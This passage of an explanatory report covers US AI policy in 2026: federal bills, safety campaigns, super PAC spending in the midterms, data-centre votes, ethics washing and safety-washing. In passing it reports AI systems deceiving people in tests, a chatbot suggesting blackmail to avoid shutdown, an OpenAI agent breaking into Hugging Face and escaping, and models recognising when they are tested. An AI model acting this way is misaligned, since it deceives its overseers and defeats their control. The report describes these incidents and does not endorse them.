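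By the time a regulator can show that a system exceeds human abilities, it may be too late to stop it, so the bill bans "precursor characteristics" as well as superintelligence itself. These include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive people or to modify the system's own functions. Read literally, the list could cover models already on sale, since current models have deceived people in laboratory tests. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, so its reach would depend largely on how the department defined these terms.

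### How the federal proposals compare

| Proposal | Who sets the standard? | Who checks? | What happens on breach? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | The company, subject to minimum standards from the commerce secretary | Outside auditors and licensed verifiers | Up to $1 million a day | Discussion draft; partly replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | The company, subject to minimum requirements from a new under secretary | Outside auditors; licensed verifiers for the largest companies | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | Introduced; in House committees while Trahan revises it |
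| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security | The same department | Up to $2 million a day; $20 million for defying an emergency order | Introduced; in the House Homeland Security Committee |
| Sanders–Casar bill | A new AI department | The same department, before release | No approval, so no lawful release | Unveiled in September; not enacted |

Safety groups largely agree on the middle of this table and disagree on the bottom row. Steinhauser said Sanders and Casar "deserve credit" for taking superintelligence seriously, but the Alliance for Secure AI did not endorse their ban and asked for "a more measured approach". ControlAI and PauseAI already campaign for such measures. The disagreement is partly about tactics. Steinhauser himself wants something ambitious, an enforceable agreement between the United States and China to end what he calls reckless competition, but a group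 that works with Republicans such as Moran has reason to avoid a bill whose best-known supporters are progressives.

### Prospects in the next Congress

Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Lieu still wants the Kill Switch Act passed in the final weeks.

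The Democrats will control both houses in January, and Lieu will hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats. He accepts that federal rules could displace some state rules, but he has said he would reject a bill that prevents states from setting stricter ones. He is drafting his own bill to set minimum federal standards on testing, audits and disclosure.

House Democrats Whitesides and Beyer have joined Moran to launch the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes it as the first congressional caucus devoted to the safety and security risks of advanced AI. Whitesides rejects the choice between doing nothing and banning AI, which puts the caucus closer to the Kill Switch Act than to Sanders. A caucus is informal and cannot send bills to the floor, so it can mainly recruit members and build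 support. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wants a more powerful joint committee of both houses, which could write legislation and would be modelled on the one that oversaw atomic energy from 1946.

A federal law with audits and incident reporting now looks more likely than at any time since 2023. The main obstacle will be President Trump, who can veto whatever Congress passes unless two-thirds of both houses vote to override him. He has asked for light national rules that replace state ones, while the Democrats' leading proposals would keep stricter state laws in place. The proposed superintelligence ban is the least likely to pass, because Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins superintelligence wins.

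## How did AI risk become an election issue in the United States?

For about a decade, people who feared an AI catastrophe tried mainly to persuade academics, officials and AI developers. Around 2025 some of them turned to the general public, which the Philadelphia Inquirer calls a change of strategy. Rival AI factions spent more than $70 million on congressional races in the November 2026 midterms. Most voters told exit pollsters that AI and data centres had mattered to their vote, though few of those voters seem to have been thinking about extinction.

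### A book and a statement

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a short book for readers with no technical background. It became a New York Times bestseller. Their argument has four steps:

1. Engineers do not write a modern AI system's behaviour line by line. They grow it, by adjusting billions of numbers until the system's output scores well.
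2. That process can leave a system with drives that nobody chose. Evolution shaped people to seek food rich in energy, for example, and people went on to invent sweeteners that contain almost none.
3. A superintelligence with drives of its own would have reason to take resources that people need to live, and people could not stop it.
4. Engineers normally learn from failures and try again, but here the first failure would be the last.

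Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments should prohibit superintelligence by treaty. They suggest that even clusters of more than eight of the best 2024 chips should require international monitoring. Their argument is weakest between its second and third steps, because showing that training can produce unwanted drives doesn't show that it will always produce lethal ones, or that developers would miss every warning in weaker systems. Justifying the word "everyone" in the title would require near certainty on both points. A reader who thinks the argument is only fairly likely to be right could still want a ban.

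The Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. Signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did people with no connection to AI research, such as Prince Harry and the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who had signed the 2023 extinction statement, did not. Requiring public support also suited the new strategy, because it made public opinion part of the case for a ban.

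### Paying for an audience

Campaigners then began paying people who already had large audiences. ControlAI's own YouTube videos drew just over 8,000 views in total across 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science channel SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million.

Other groups train creators or pay for whole projects. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley, asks experienced creators to devote 60% of their output during the programme to AI's effects on society, including workplace automation as well as catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month. Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic in 2022 and founded the research group Palisade Research, told the fellows that there was now plenty of research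 on how AI could evade control and that the field needed people to explain it.

View counts are a poor measure of persuasion. Hank Green, who made the sponsored SciShow episode, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". Audiences may also respond to a video's title more than its argument. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deeper in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views.

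The campaign's opponents say such language is dangerous. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". A Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

### Alarming events in 2026

Campaigners could also cite real examples, such as the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model and the OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed in July. In September an Anthropic researcher's resignation drew public attention, and company chiefs responded by calling for a slowdown.

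Public hostility to the AI industry was already strong before the summer's incidents and the resignation. A Gallup survey in May, cited in Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), found that seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their own community. The escaped agent made loss of control easier to imagine, and the summer's incidents and the resignation may have deepened the hostility.

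### The rival super PACs

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing. It was modelled on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a huge fund, punishing candidates who favour unwelcome rules and rewarding allies in both parties. If the threat is frightening enough, a group can also influence legislators without spending money on their races.

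Public First started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave its $40 million to the nonprofit arm and barred the use of the gift for elections. But if the gift pays for the nonprofit's research and lobbying, the network can spend more of other donors' money on campaigns.

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together also want stronger rules, but Gage places both among the AI Populists, who want to make the industry's money a liability for any politician who benefits from it.

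| Network | Main funders | What it wants | Results in the general election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna ($25 million) | Light regulation and one federal law that overrides state laws | Won mostly in safe seats; lost one or three competitive races, depending on the count |
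| Public First | Amodei and Anthropic researchers; Anthropic funds the nonprofit arm | Binding rules for frontier companies | Four prominent Democrats won; four of five Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI industry employees and unions of teachers and professors | To make AI industry money politically toxic | All five targets lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic Party donors | To make Democrats the party that stands up to the industry | All six targets lost |

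According to Gage, networks on the industry's side had spent $27.9 million on messages for or against candidates by 6 November, while the safety and populist groups had spent $44.4 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) uses a different tracker and gives a slightly higher combined total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The side that wanted stronger rules spent more in these elections, although big technology companies spend far more than safety groups on lobbying.

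### The fight over Alex Bores

The networks fought hardest over the June Democratic primary in Manhattan's 12th Congressional District, where Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, was running. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Fortune (2026) reports a total of $27 million for both sides, probably because it includes smaller groups allied with Public First.

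Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. On election night Lasher told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Leading the Future stopped Bores, the author of an AI safety law, from reaching Congress but did not gain an ally. Public First spent nearly twice as much, and its candidate lost. The race is weak evidence of how either side's spending affects elections, because the two campaigns may have cancelled each other out and because voters had another candidate who took AI risk seriously.

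Both networks became more cautious afterwards. Sledge calculated that they had put $50.7 million into primaries, and that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Backing near-certain winners costs little and earns goodwill from people who will be in Congress. White (2026) points out in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that it also improves a super PAC's apparent success rate. In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

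### Who won in November

Reports of Leading the Future's record in competitive general-election races differ. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts one race and one defeat, and Gage counts three races and three defeats. The candidates in Gage's count are:

- **Darline Graham, South Carolina Senate.** Both writers include this race. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Graham, a Republican, according to Stan, while Gage found $3.2 million in federal filings. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline".
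- **Aaron Flint, Montana's 1st District.** The network's Republican arm spent about $590,000 on Flint. The race was still too close to call on 4 November, when Hashim published.
- **Laurie Buckhout, North Carolina's 1st District.** White reports that the network's $509,000 went to Buckhout's primary campaign. Whether to count this as a general-election race depends on whether one looks at when the network spent the money or at what happened to the candidate.

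Both counts leave out Florida's 25th District, where Leading the Future supported Democrat Jared Moskowitz, who won, and Public First supported Republican Scott Singer. Gage lists the result separately from the network's wins in safe seats, so the claim that Leading the Future lost every competitive race is a little too strong.

Public First's Democratic winners included Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who unseated a Republican congressman in Colorado. Of the five Republicans whose races Gage lists, only Pete Ricketts, a senator from Nebraska, won. A guess based only on party, that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose, would have been right for eight of these nine candidates.

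The populist groups' perfect record is also weak evidence of their influence. Their eleven targets were ten people, because both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in an election where Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. The Democratic wave cannot explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance opposed, but one race is not enough to show that the groups affected the results.

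A fairer test would compare whether the Republicans these groups attacked lost more support than similar Republicans they did not attack. It would also have to account for what the advertisements were about. Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, reports that the television and digital advertisements of Leading the Future and Public First largely avoided AI. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together did campaign on AI, so their races would be the better place to look for an effect.

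White's figures for the wider technology industry also need careful reading, because they combine cryptocurrency and AI money. Super PACs for the two industries lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election, and $74.7 million of their money went to the losing side. More than $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money spent on the Ohio Senate race.

### Data centres on the ballot

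Voters had a more direct say on data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, through 41 local ballot measures. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build them. The industry's one success was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) counts two industry successes, but most other reports count one.

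The margins averaged 49 points, according to Fortune. Some measures were severe. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that voters in Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into the city's charter, while those in Perry, Ohio, put financial and operating conditions on large companies that want tax breaks.

These votes avoid the problem of the Democratic wave, since the measures named no candidate or party. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said at a Newsweek event that Democratic and Republican areas had voted much alike. But the 41 places were not a random sample of the country. Almost half the measures were in Ohio, and people rarely organise a local vote on data centres unless residents are already angry about one. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic adviser at the same event, warned against reading a national mandate into the results, because some areas want the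 investment.

### Did AI move votes?

Polls on this seem to contradict each other, but they asked different things.

| Poll | What people were asked about | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, October 2026 | The most important issue facing the country | 3% chose AI data centres | Reason |
| Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, after the election | What drove their vote | 1% chose AI, the lowest of the options | Mills |
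| NBC News exit poll, November 2026 | How large a factor AI and data centres were in their vote | 56% said crucial or major | Gage |
| Gallup, May 2026 | An AI data centre in their own community | Seven in ten opposed it | Newsweek |

In the first two polls, people had to choose one issue, while in the exit poll they could rate each issue separately. Suppose every voter considers prices, corruption and data centres major factors but cares most about prices. Data centres would then score 100% on the exit poll's question and zero on a question about the top issue, and both results would be correct.

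The exit poll shows that many voters were thinking about AI and data centres, but not that these issues changed many votes. Hiscott and Hendrycks's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (2026) notes that more people cited government corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war. Voters can also feel strongly about data centres without changing their vote. Most self-identified Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republicans, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

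Reason argues that it was a data-centre election anyway. Almost nobody would have named data centres as the top issue in 2024, so 3% is a sharp rise. Voters' main complaint about them is that they may raise electricity prices, and the cost of living was the top concern in the NBC poll, so that figure probably includes some anger about data centres. These are fair points about the subject's growing importance, but Reason also reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. It suggests that Republicans had turned against data centres too, so Democrats could not distinguish themselves as clearly on the issue. Another possibility is that the issue won few votes that Democrats did not already have.

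Newsweek offers evidence on the other side. It had rated every member of Congress on AI policy, and 13 of the first 15 House Republicans known to have lost were "boosters", meaning that they favoured rapid adoption. This alone does not show that being a booster hurt them, because boosters may have been just as common among the Republicans who kept their seats. Newsweek's averages show that congressional Republicans as a group leaned towards building data centres.

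Hashim's judgement fits this evidence best. AI does not seem to have decided how people voted, except in some local races and ballot measures. Democrats won because President Trump and his party were unpopular on many issues, including AI. AI may have made a difference in a very close race, but nobody has identified one where it clearly did.

### What were voters afraid of?

None of the four polls in the table asked about catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute asked about it in a survey of 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted it developed as fast as possible. The Institute campaigns for a prohibition, and few people would object to requiring proof of safety, but the gap is too wide for wording alone to explain.

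In the Seismic Foundation's research, extinction ranked last among people's concerns about AI. Most Americans would probably accept strict rules on superintelligence, but few would choose a candidate over the issue.

People had more practical complaints about data centres, citing electricity bills, water use and environmental damage. Brent Buchanan, who runs Cygnal, heard people in focus groups describe data centres as "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". Some wondered whether the buildings would be used to spy on them. When researchers explained that data centres support services such as Netflix and satellite navigation, some participants replied that those already worked well enough.

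People also worried about jobs. Young union members in Michigan told Mamo they feared spending years and taking on debt to learn a trade that AI would then take over. Mamo thought voters were less angry about any one thing AI had done than about a world changing faster than they could control. That feeling somewhat resembles the fear of losing control of AI, although the voters were thinking of their own lives, not a machine that resists its operators.

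Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found advertisements about "tech accountability" in 136 races for Congress or governor, and Democratic campaigns used them more than four times as often as Republican ones. Tech Oversight wants tighter regulation of technology companies and presents the total as proof that the message works. The report's search terms included "data center", "big tech", "surveillance" and "kids online", but not "superintelligence" or "extinction". The total therefore measures hostility to the industry and worry about children, and is little evidence of fear of catastrophe.

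Abdul El-Sayed, a Michigan Democrat, came closest to testing that fear with voters. He called AI the most important issue of the election, proposed a ban on superintelligence and won a Senate seat. But he tied AI to jobs and the cost of living, and he won in a year when Democrats also took Senate seats in Kansas and Texas.

AI safety campaigners have gained allies with different motives. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute boasts that AI is the only issue on which Bannon, Beck, Sanders and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader are fighting for the same thing. The alliance is broad partly because its members do not have to agree about extinction. It could also slow AI development in a way safety groups did not plan. Hashim reports that after the election Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans on data centres might affect about 45% of the planned growth in American capacity.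 A ban that voters adopt to keep their electricity bills down would limit the computing power available for frontier models, but it would not make those models safer, and companies could build data centres elsewhere.

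## What is ethics washing, and how can it be recognised?

By 2018, academics and technology workers were accusing AI companies of "ethics washing", or displaying ethical commitments that do not constrain them. The term is modelled on "greenwashing", the practice of making a business look kinder to the environment than it is. In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, Wagner (2018) credits "ethics washing" to Chris Marsden, who used it at a conference in Cambridge in May 2018.

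### Google's principles and its nine-day council

Much of the early criticism concerned Google. In 2018 Google was developing AI for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking it to stop, according to Digital Trends, and dozens resigned. Google said it would not renew the contract. On 7 June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published seven AI principles, which he called "concrete standards" that would govern research, products and business decisions. Google also listed uses it would not pursue, including weapons and anything likely to cause overall harm, as City AM's *Google chief executive Sundar Pichai sets out AI principles* (2018) reported.

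Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, called the pledge vague in the headline, which was a common reaction. A ban on "overall harm" is vague because Google itself weighs the harm against the benefit. The rule on weapons was firmer because outsiders can usually recognise a weapon. It also meant giving up some business. Greene (2018), in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, told customers that the company would turn down certain kinds of government contract. Google removed the weapons pledge in 2025.

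Google's next step required much less of it. On 26 March 2019 it announced a council of outside advisers to consider questions such as facial recognition and military work. Piper (2019) reported in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* that the council would have had eight members and met four times that year. The members were unpaid, and Google could ignore their advice. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it. One member had declined to serve, and more than 2,400 employees had signed a petition against another, Kay Coles James of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her past comments about transgender people and immigrants.

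People who followed the episode disagreed about whether Google had meant the council to matter. Liz O'Sullivan, who had left another company over its work on Maven, told the Press Herald that boards with no power to restrain a company seem to exist "for the press of it all". Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who had agreed to serve, said she didn't think Google was "that stupid". She thought companies worried about liability and wanted to show they had tried their best. Both could be right, since a company can sincerely want advice and still keep the freedom to ignore it. Both times, Google changed its plans because of its employees, who had more power over it than the council would have had.

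### Ethics in place of law

Wagner thought ethics had become "the new 'industry self-regulation'", an easy option for companies and governments that could not or would not regulate. At one conference, a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved. DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, but she blamed the British government for that.

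Wagner also criticised the European Commission's plan to base AI ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter is already law, so people can go to court when someone violates their rights. They can't do that when a company ignores a guideline, so rewriting rights as ethical advice could weaken those rights.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger helped write those guidelines as one of 52 members of an expert group. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta count 26 members from companies or their lobbying associations and four experts in ethics. Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, were responsible for defining "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. They proposed several, including research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens and automatically identifying people by facial recognition. Industry members pushed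 to delete the term "red lines". The final version, published in April 2019, contained neither that term nor "non-negotiable", and companies did not have to follow any of it.

Metzinger told university leaders he had concluded that companies were trying to "organise and cultivate ethical debates" to delay or avoid regulation, Times Higher Education reported. His conclusion has some support, because the group writing the guidelines was also supposed to recommend laws but suspended that discussion in November 2018 for fear of not finishing the guidelines on time. Any delay was temporary, though. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the final law bans some practices outright, including social scoring. In extracts from his article in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger calls the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately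 vague", but also the best in the world.

One cut resulted from a dispute among ethics experts, not from industry. Metzinger and others had drafted a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems intelligent enough to become independent, which was the passage closest to the concerns of the AI safety community. The group reduced it to a footnote after Virginia Dignum, an ethicist, and Luciano Floridi, a philosopher, threatened to leave if it stayed in.

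### Who pays for AI ethics research?

Rodrigo Ochigame worked for 14 months in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, then accused the field of serving the industry in The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019). Ochigame distinguishes three possible policies for a technology:

1. No law, which leaves companies with voluntary principles.
2. Moderate laws that require technical adjustments but barely affect profits.
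3. Strict laws that limit or ban the technology.

Ochigame argues that companies can accept having no legal rules or mild ones, and that they promote "ethical AI" to avoid laws that would restrict or ban the technology. In 2019, four American cities banned facial recognition, while Microsoft lobbied in Washington state for a milder law that would require tests for bias. Such a law presupposes that the police will use the software. Ochigame adds that some large companies may even prefer mild rules to none, which is the regulatory capture charge applied to bias tests.

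Ochigame's main example fits the theory less well. The Partnership on AI, which five technology companies had founded, drafted advice for California on algorithms that help decide who stays in jail before trial. Ochigame's group thought no adjustment could make these tools fair, but the draft listed requirements for using them responsibly. The lab's director, Joichi Ito, complained privately that the Partnership would "water down" objections. But Ochigame concedes that none of the Partnership's major companies sold such tools. They may have preferred technical fixes to bans out of habit, but they were not protecting their own sales.

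Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, tried to measure how many academics had received money from the technology industry. They listed the tenure-track research professors of computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto and searched their websites and CVs for records of money from any of 14 technology companies. A professor with at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI since 2015 counted as an AI ethics researcher.

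| Professors | Had received a grant or award | Had any financial tie, including past jobs and student funding |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| With a paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

These percentages leave out professors who published too little about their funding, including 16 of the 49 ethics researchers. The share for ethics researchers would be 39% if none of the 16 had received a grant or award, and 71% if all had. AI researchers in general had received grants and awards just as often, so the count does not show that companies seek out ethicists. It also treats one small award from years ago the same as a large current grant. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that their results may not apply beyond elite universities, where funding is concentrated.

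The count cannot show whether the money changed anyone's conclusions. Abdalla and Abdalla make that argument by comparing technology companies with tobacco companies, whose research council spent most of its money on work unrelated to the health effects of smoking. The council could steer a field without falsifying results. But the tobacco companies' motives became clear only when lawsuits forced them to release internal documents. Abdalla and Abdalla had no such documents from technology companies, so they do not claim that these companies intended to influence research. They think the funding influences research anyway, as researchers adapt their questions to what funders like. That is plausible, but there are exceptions. The AI Now Institute took early money from Microsoft, Google and DeepMind and still became a persistent critic of the industry.

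### Gebru's exit from Google

Companies have more direct power over the ethics researchers they employ. In December 2020, Timnit Gebru, a leader of Google's ethical AI team, left the company after it asked her to withdraw the "Stochastic Parrots" paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru says Google fired her over an email in which she accused it of paying lip service to diversity. Google's head of AI research, Jeff Dean, said she had offered to resign and the company had accepted, according to Fortune (2020). MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that more than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest.

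Google and Gebru disagree about who ended her job, but they agree that Google, which had hired her to study the ethics of AI, asked her to withdraw a paper about a technology it was developing. The company may have had good reasons, but her team did not have the final word on its own research. In the email, published in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, Gebru advised colleagues to stop writing documents and look for ways to put pressure on the company from outside.

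Her experience was unusually public, but other ethics staff have described similar weaknesses. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a study of people who do this work at technology companies, found that ethics is hard to quantify in businesses that reward measurable results. Frequent reorganisations also break up the relationships that ethics staff depend on. People who raise problems take a personal risk, especially if they come from marginalised backgrounds. Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023) calls the teams' effectiveness "spotty at best", which still means that they sometimes succeed and are not purely for show.

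### When is an ethics office only symbolic?

By the end of 2019, some critics had begun to treat the word "ethics" as a warning sign. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, calls this a mistake too. "Ethics bashers" assume that ethics is whatever a company's ethics board does, that philosophy competes with political organising, and that moral philosophers have little to offer on practical problems. Bietti answers that moral philosophy can be used to examine any policy, including self-regulation. The critics need it too, since someone who wants to ban facial recognition because no bias test could make it acceptable is making an ethical argument.

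Wagner proposed six minimum criteria that outsiders can use to judge whether a company's ethics initiative is genuine. A serious initiative involves outsiders early and regularly, allows independent oversight, explains its decisions and keeps to a stable set of standards. It does not replace legal rights with ethics, and it states what happens when its commitments conflict with the law.

*How Can We Know if You are Serious?* (2025), an article in the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy*, concentrates on ethics offices. Some definitions of ethics washing, such as Metzinger's, depend on a company's intentions, which outsiders can rarely prove. The article instead compares what the company advertises with what it does. An office is symbolic if it has no power, meaning that it cannot get other departments to do anything they would not have done anyway. To have power, it must meet three conditions:

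- It helps the company deal with uncertainty, for instance about how a product will affect people or how regulators will react.
- The company could not easily replace it.
- Its work is so closely connected to other departments' work that closing it would quickly disrupt the business.

Google's council would have failed the last condition, because product teams could have carried on without it. An office is more likely to meet all three when customers, governments or people the company needs, such as investors and engineers with scarce skills, insist on ethical conduct. The employees who opposed Project Maven had this kind of influence.

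The article turns these conditions into questions that a journalist or regulator could ask. Can the office refuse a project, and has it ever done so? Do other departments follow its decisions? Who can dismiss its members, and may former employees criticise the company? Suppose one office reviewed 40 products last year, required changes to ten and stopped two, while another reviewed 40 and changed none. The second office may be symbolic, but its colleagues might have dropped their worst ideas before the review, so an investigator would also have to ask about abandoned projects.

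A company with a powerful ethics office can still engage in ethics washing. The office may be too small for the company, managers may bypass it when a deadline is close, or executives may use it to hide misconduct. The article also argues that a company that advertises its ethics owes the public answers, so its silence is some evidence of ethics washing. This is fair as long as silence is treated as weak evidence, since companies also keep quiet to protect trade secrets.

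### Safety-washing

By early 2023, the AI safety community had its own version of the ethics-washing accusation. *Beware safety-washing*, a post on the community's forums, describes several ways a company can create a false impression of safety. The company might choose the most convenient kind of safety research, publicise a safety team that has little power, or encourage the idea that worries about AI are crazy.

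The post gives another example of how far apart the safety and ethics communities are. A company can talk about "safety" when it means that its model is unbiased and polite. Someone worried about catastrophe would see this as safety-washing, but an ethics researcher might think reducing bias is exactly what the company should be doing. The post suggests more specific terms, such as "existential safety", so that a company cannot get credit for one kind of work by doing another.

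The post compares safety-washing with greenwashing, but safety is harder to check than carbon emissions. Emissions have an agreed unit, the tonne of carbon dioxide, and an auditor can estimate a power station's emissions from the fuel it burned. AI safety has no such unit, and the worst risks concern events that have not happened, so a clean record is weak evidence of safety. Suppose one company's models have a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, and a rival's have a 0.1% chance. The riskier company would get through ten years without a disaster about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰), compared with 99% for its rival.

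AI companies' safety claims are harder to check by testing than carmakers' emissions claims. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to pollute less during official tests, and researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. AI models can also recognise tests, but nobody can safely let a model attempt a catastrophe outside the laboratory to see what it does. Companies hold much of the other evidence internally, and a result for one model may not apply to its successor a few months later.

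Outsiders can verify a promise to do something specific more easily than a promise to be safe. If a company promises that an independent tester will examine a model before release, and the tester is allowed to speak, outsiders can find out whether this happened, even if they cannot tell whether the model is safe.

### A test based on costs

When motives are hidden, economists can judge a promise by looking for a costly signal, an act that shows good faith because an insincere actor would find it too expensive to imitate. The signal has to cost a careless company more than a careful one. An expensive advertising campaign proves nothing by its expense alone, since both companies can buy the same one.

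Suppose a reputation for safety is worth 10 to any AI company, and companies can earn it by promising outside tests before every release. Keeping the promise costs a careful company 4, because it already does most of the work. Keeping it costs a careless company 12, because the company would have to hire staff, delay products and fix the problems testers found.

If someone reliably checks compliance, the careful company gains 10 − 4 = 6 by signing, while the careless one would lose 2, so only the careful company signs. The public can then tell which company is which. If nobody checks, the careless company can sign, do nothing and keep the full 10. Both companies then sign, and the public learns nothing about either from the promise.

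Most real promises fall somewhere in between. Let *p* be the chance that outsiders discover a broken promise, and let discovery cost the company 30 in fines and lost business. A company that signs and breaks the promise can expect to gain 10 − 30*p*, which is positive only while *p* is below one third. For the careful company, the alternative is to keep the promise and gain 6, so breaking it pays better only if *p* is below 2/15, or about 13%. If both companies care only about money, they behave as follows:

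| Chance of discovery | Careful company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|
| Below 13% | Signs and breaks the promise | Signs and breaks the promise |
| 13% to 33% | Signs and keeps it | Signs and breaks it |
| Above 33% | Signs and keeps it | Does not sign |

When checking is very weak, even the careful company has a reason to cheat. At checking levels between 13% and 33%, the two companies make identical promises but only one keeps them, so customers cannot tell from the promises which company that is.

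The size of the penalty matters as much as the checking. If the company lost only 8 when caught, it would gain by breaking the promise even if it were certain to be caught. A reputation for safety is probably worth more to a large developer than the maximum fine for one violation of California's SB 53, so most of the deterrent would have to come from bad publicity and repeated fines.

The test can be used to compare promises. A promise to publish a test report before each release scores well, because anyone can see whether the report exists. A promise to spend a fixed share of computing power on safety research could cost far more, but outsiders cannot check how the computing power is used. Google's council scores badly, because a careless company could have appointed eight unpaid advisers as cheaply as a careful one.

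A promise can fail this test and still do some good. If a reputation for safety were worth 15, the careless company would also sign a well-policed promise and keep it, making a profit of 3. The signature would no longer distinguish the two companies, but both would have their models tested.

The test can also make a company look careful just because it is large. Relative to what each can afford, an annual audit might cost a small company three times as much as a large one, even if both are equally careful. If only the large company signed as a result, the public might wrongly conclude that the small one was reckless.

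The calculation also assumes that a company which signs must either keep its promise or break it. If the promise is voluntary, the company can instead gain a good reputation from it while it is easy to keep, then withdraw it when it becomes difficult. A promise is more convincing if the company cannot cancel it alone, or must give long notice first.

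## Have companies kept their voluntary promises?

The largest developers can show that they did most of what they promised the White House in 2023, but many other companies can show much less. Eight of the 20 companies that signed later promises in Seoul did not publish the safety framework they had agreed to write. Nobody has established how much of the promised work companies would have done anyway.

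### What companies promised governments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the White House on subjects from testing to watermarks. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The promises applied only to new models more powerful than existing ones, and the companies intended to follow them until laws covered the same issues.

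The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, concern severe risks. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* quotes the main terms, and the law firm Freshfields describes the deadline. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls the fourth of these steps a strong commitment in advance:

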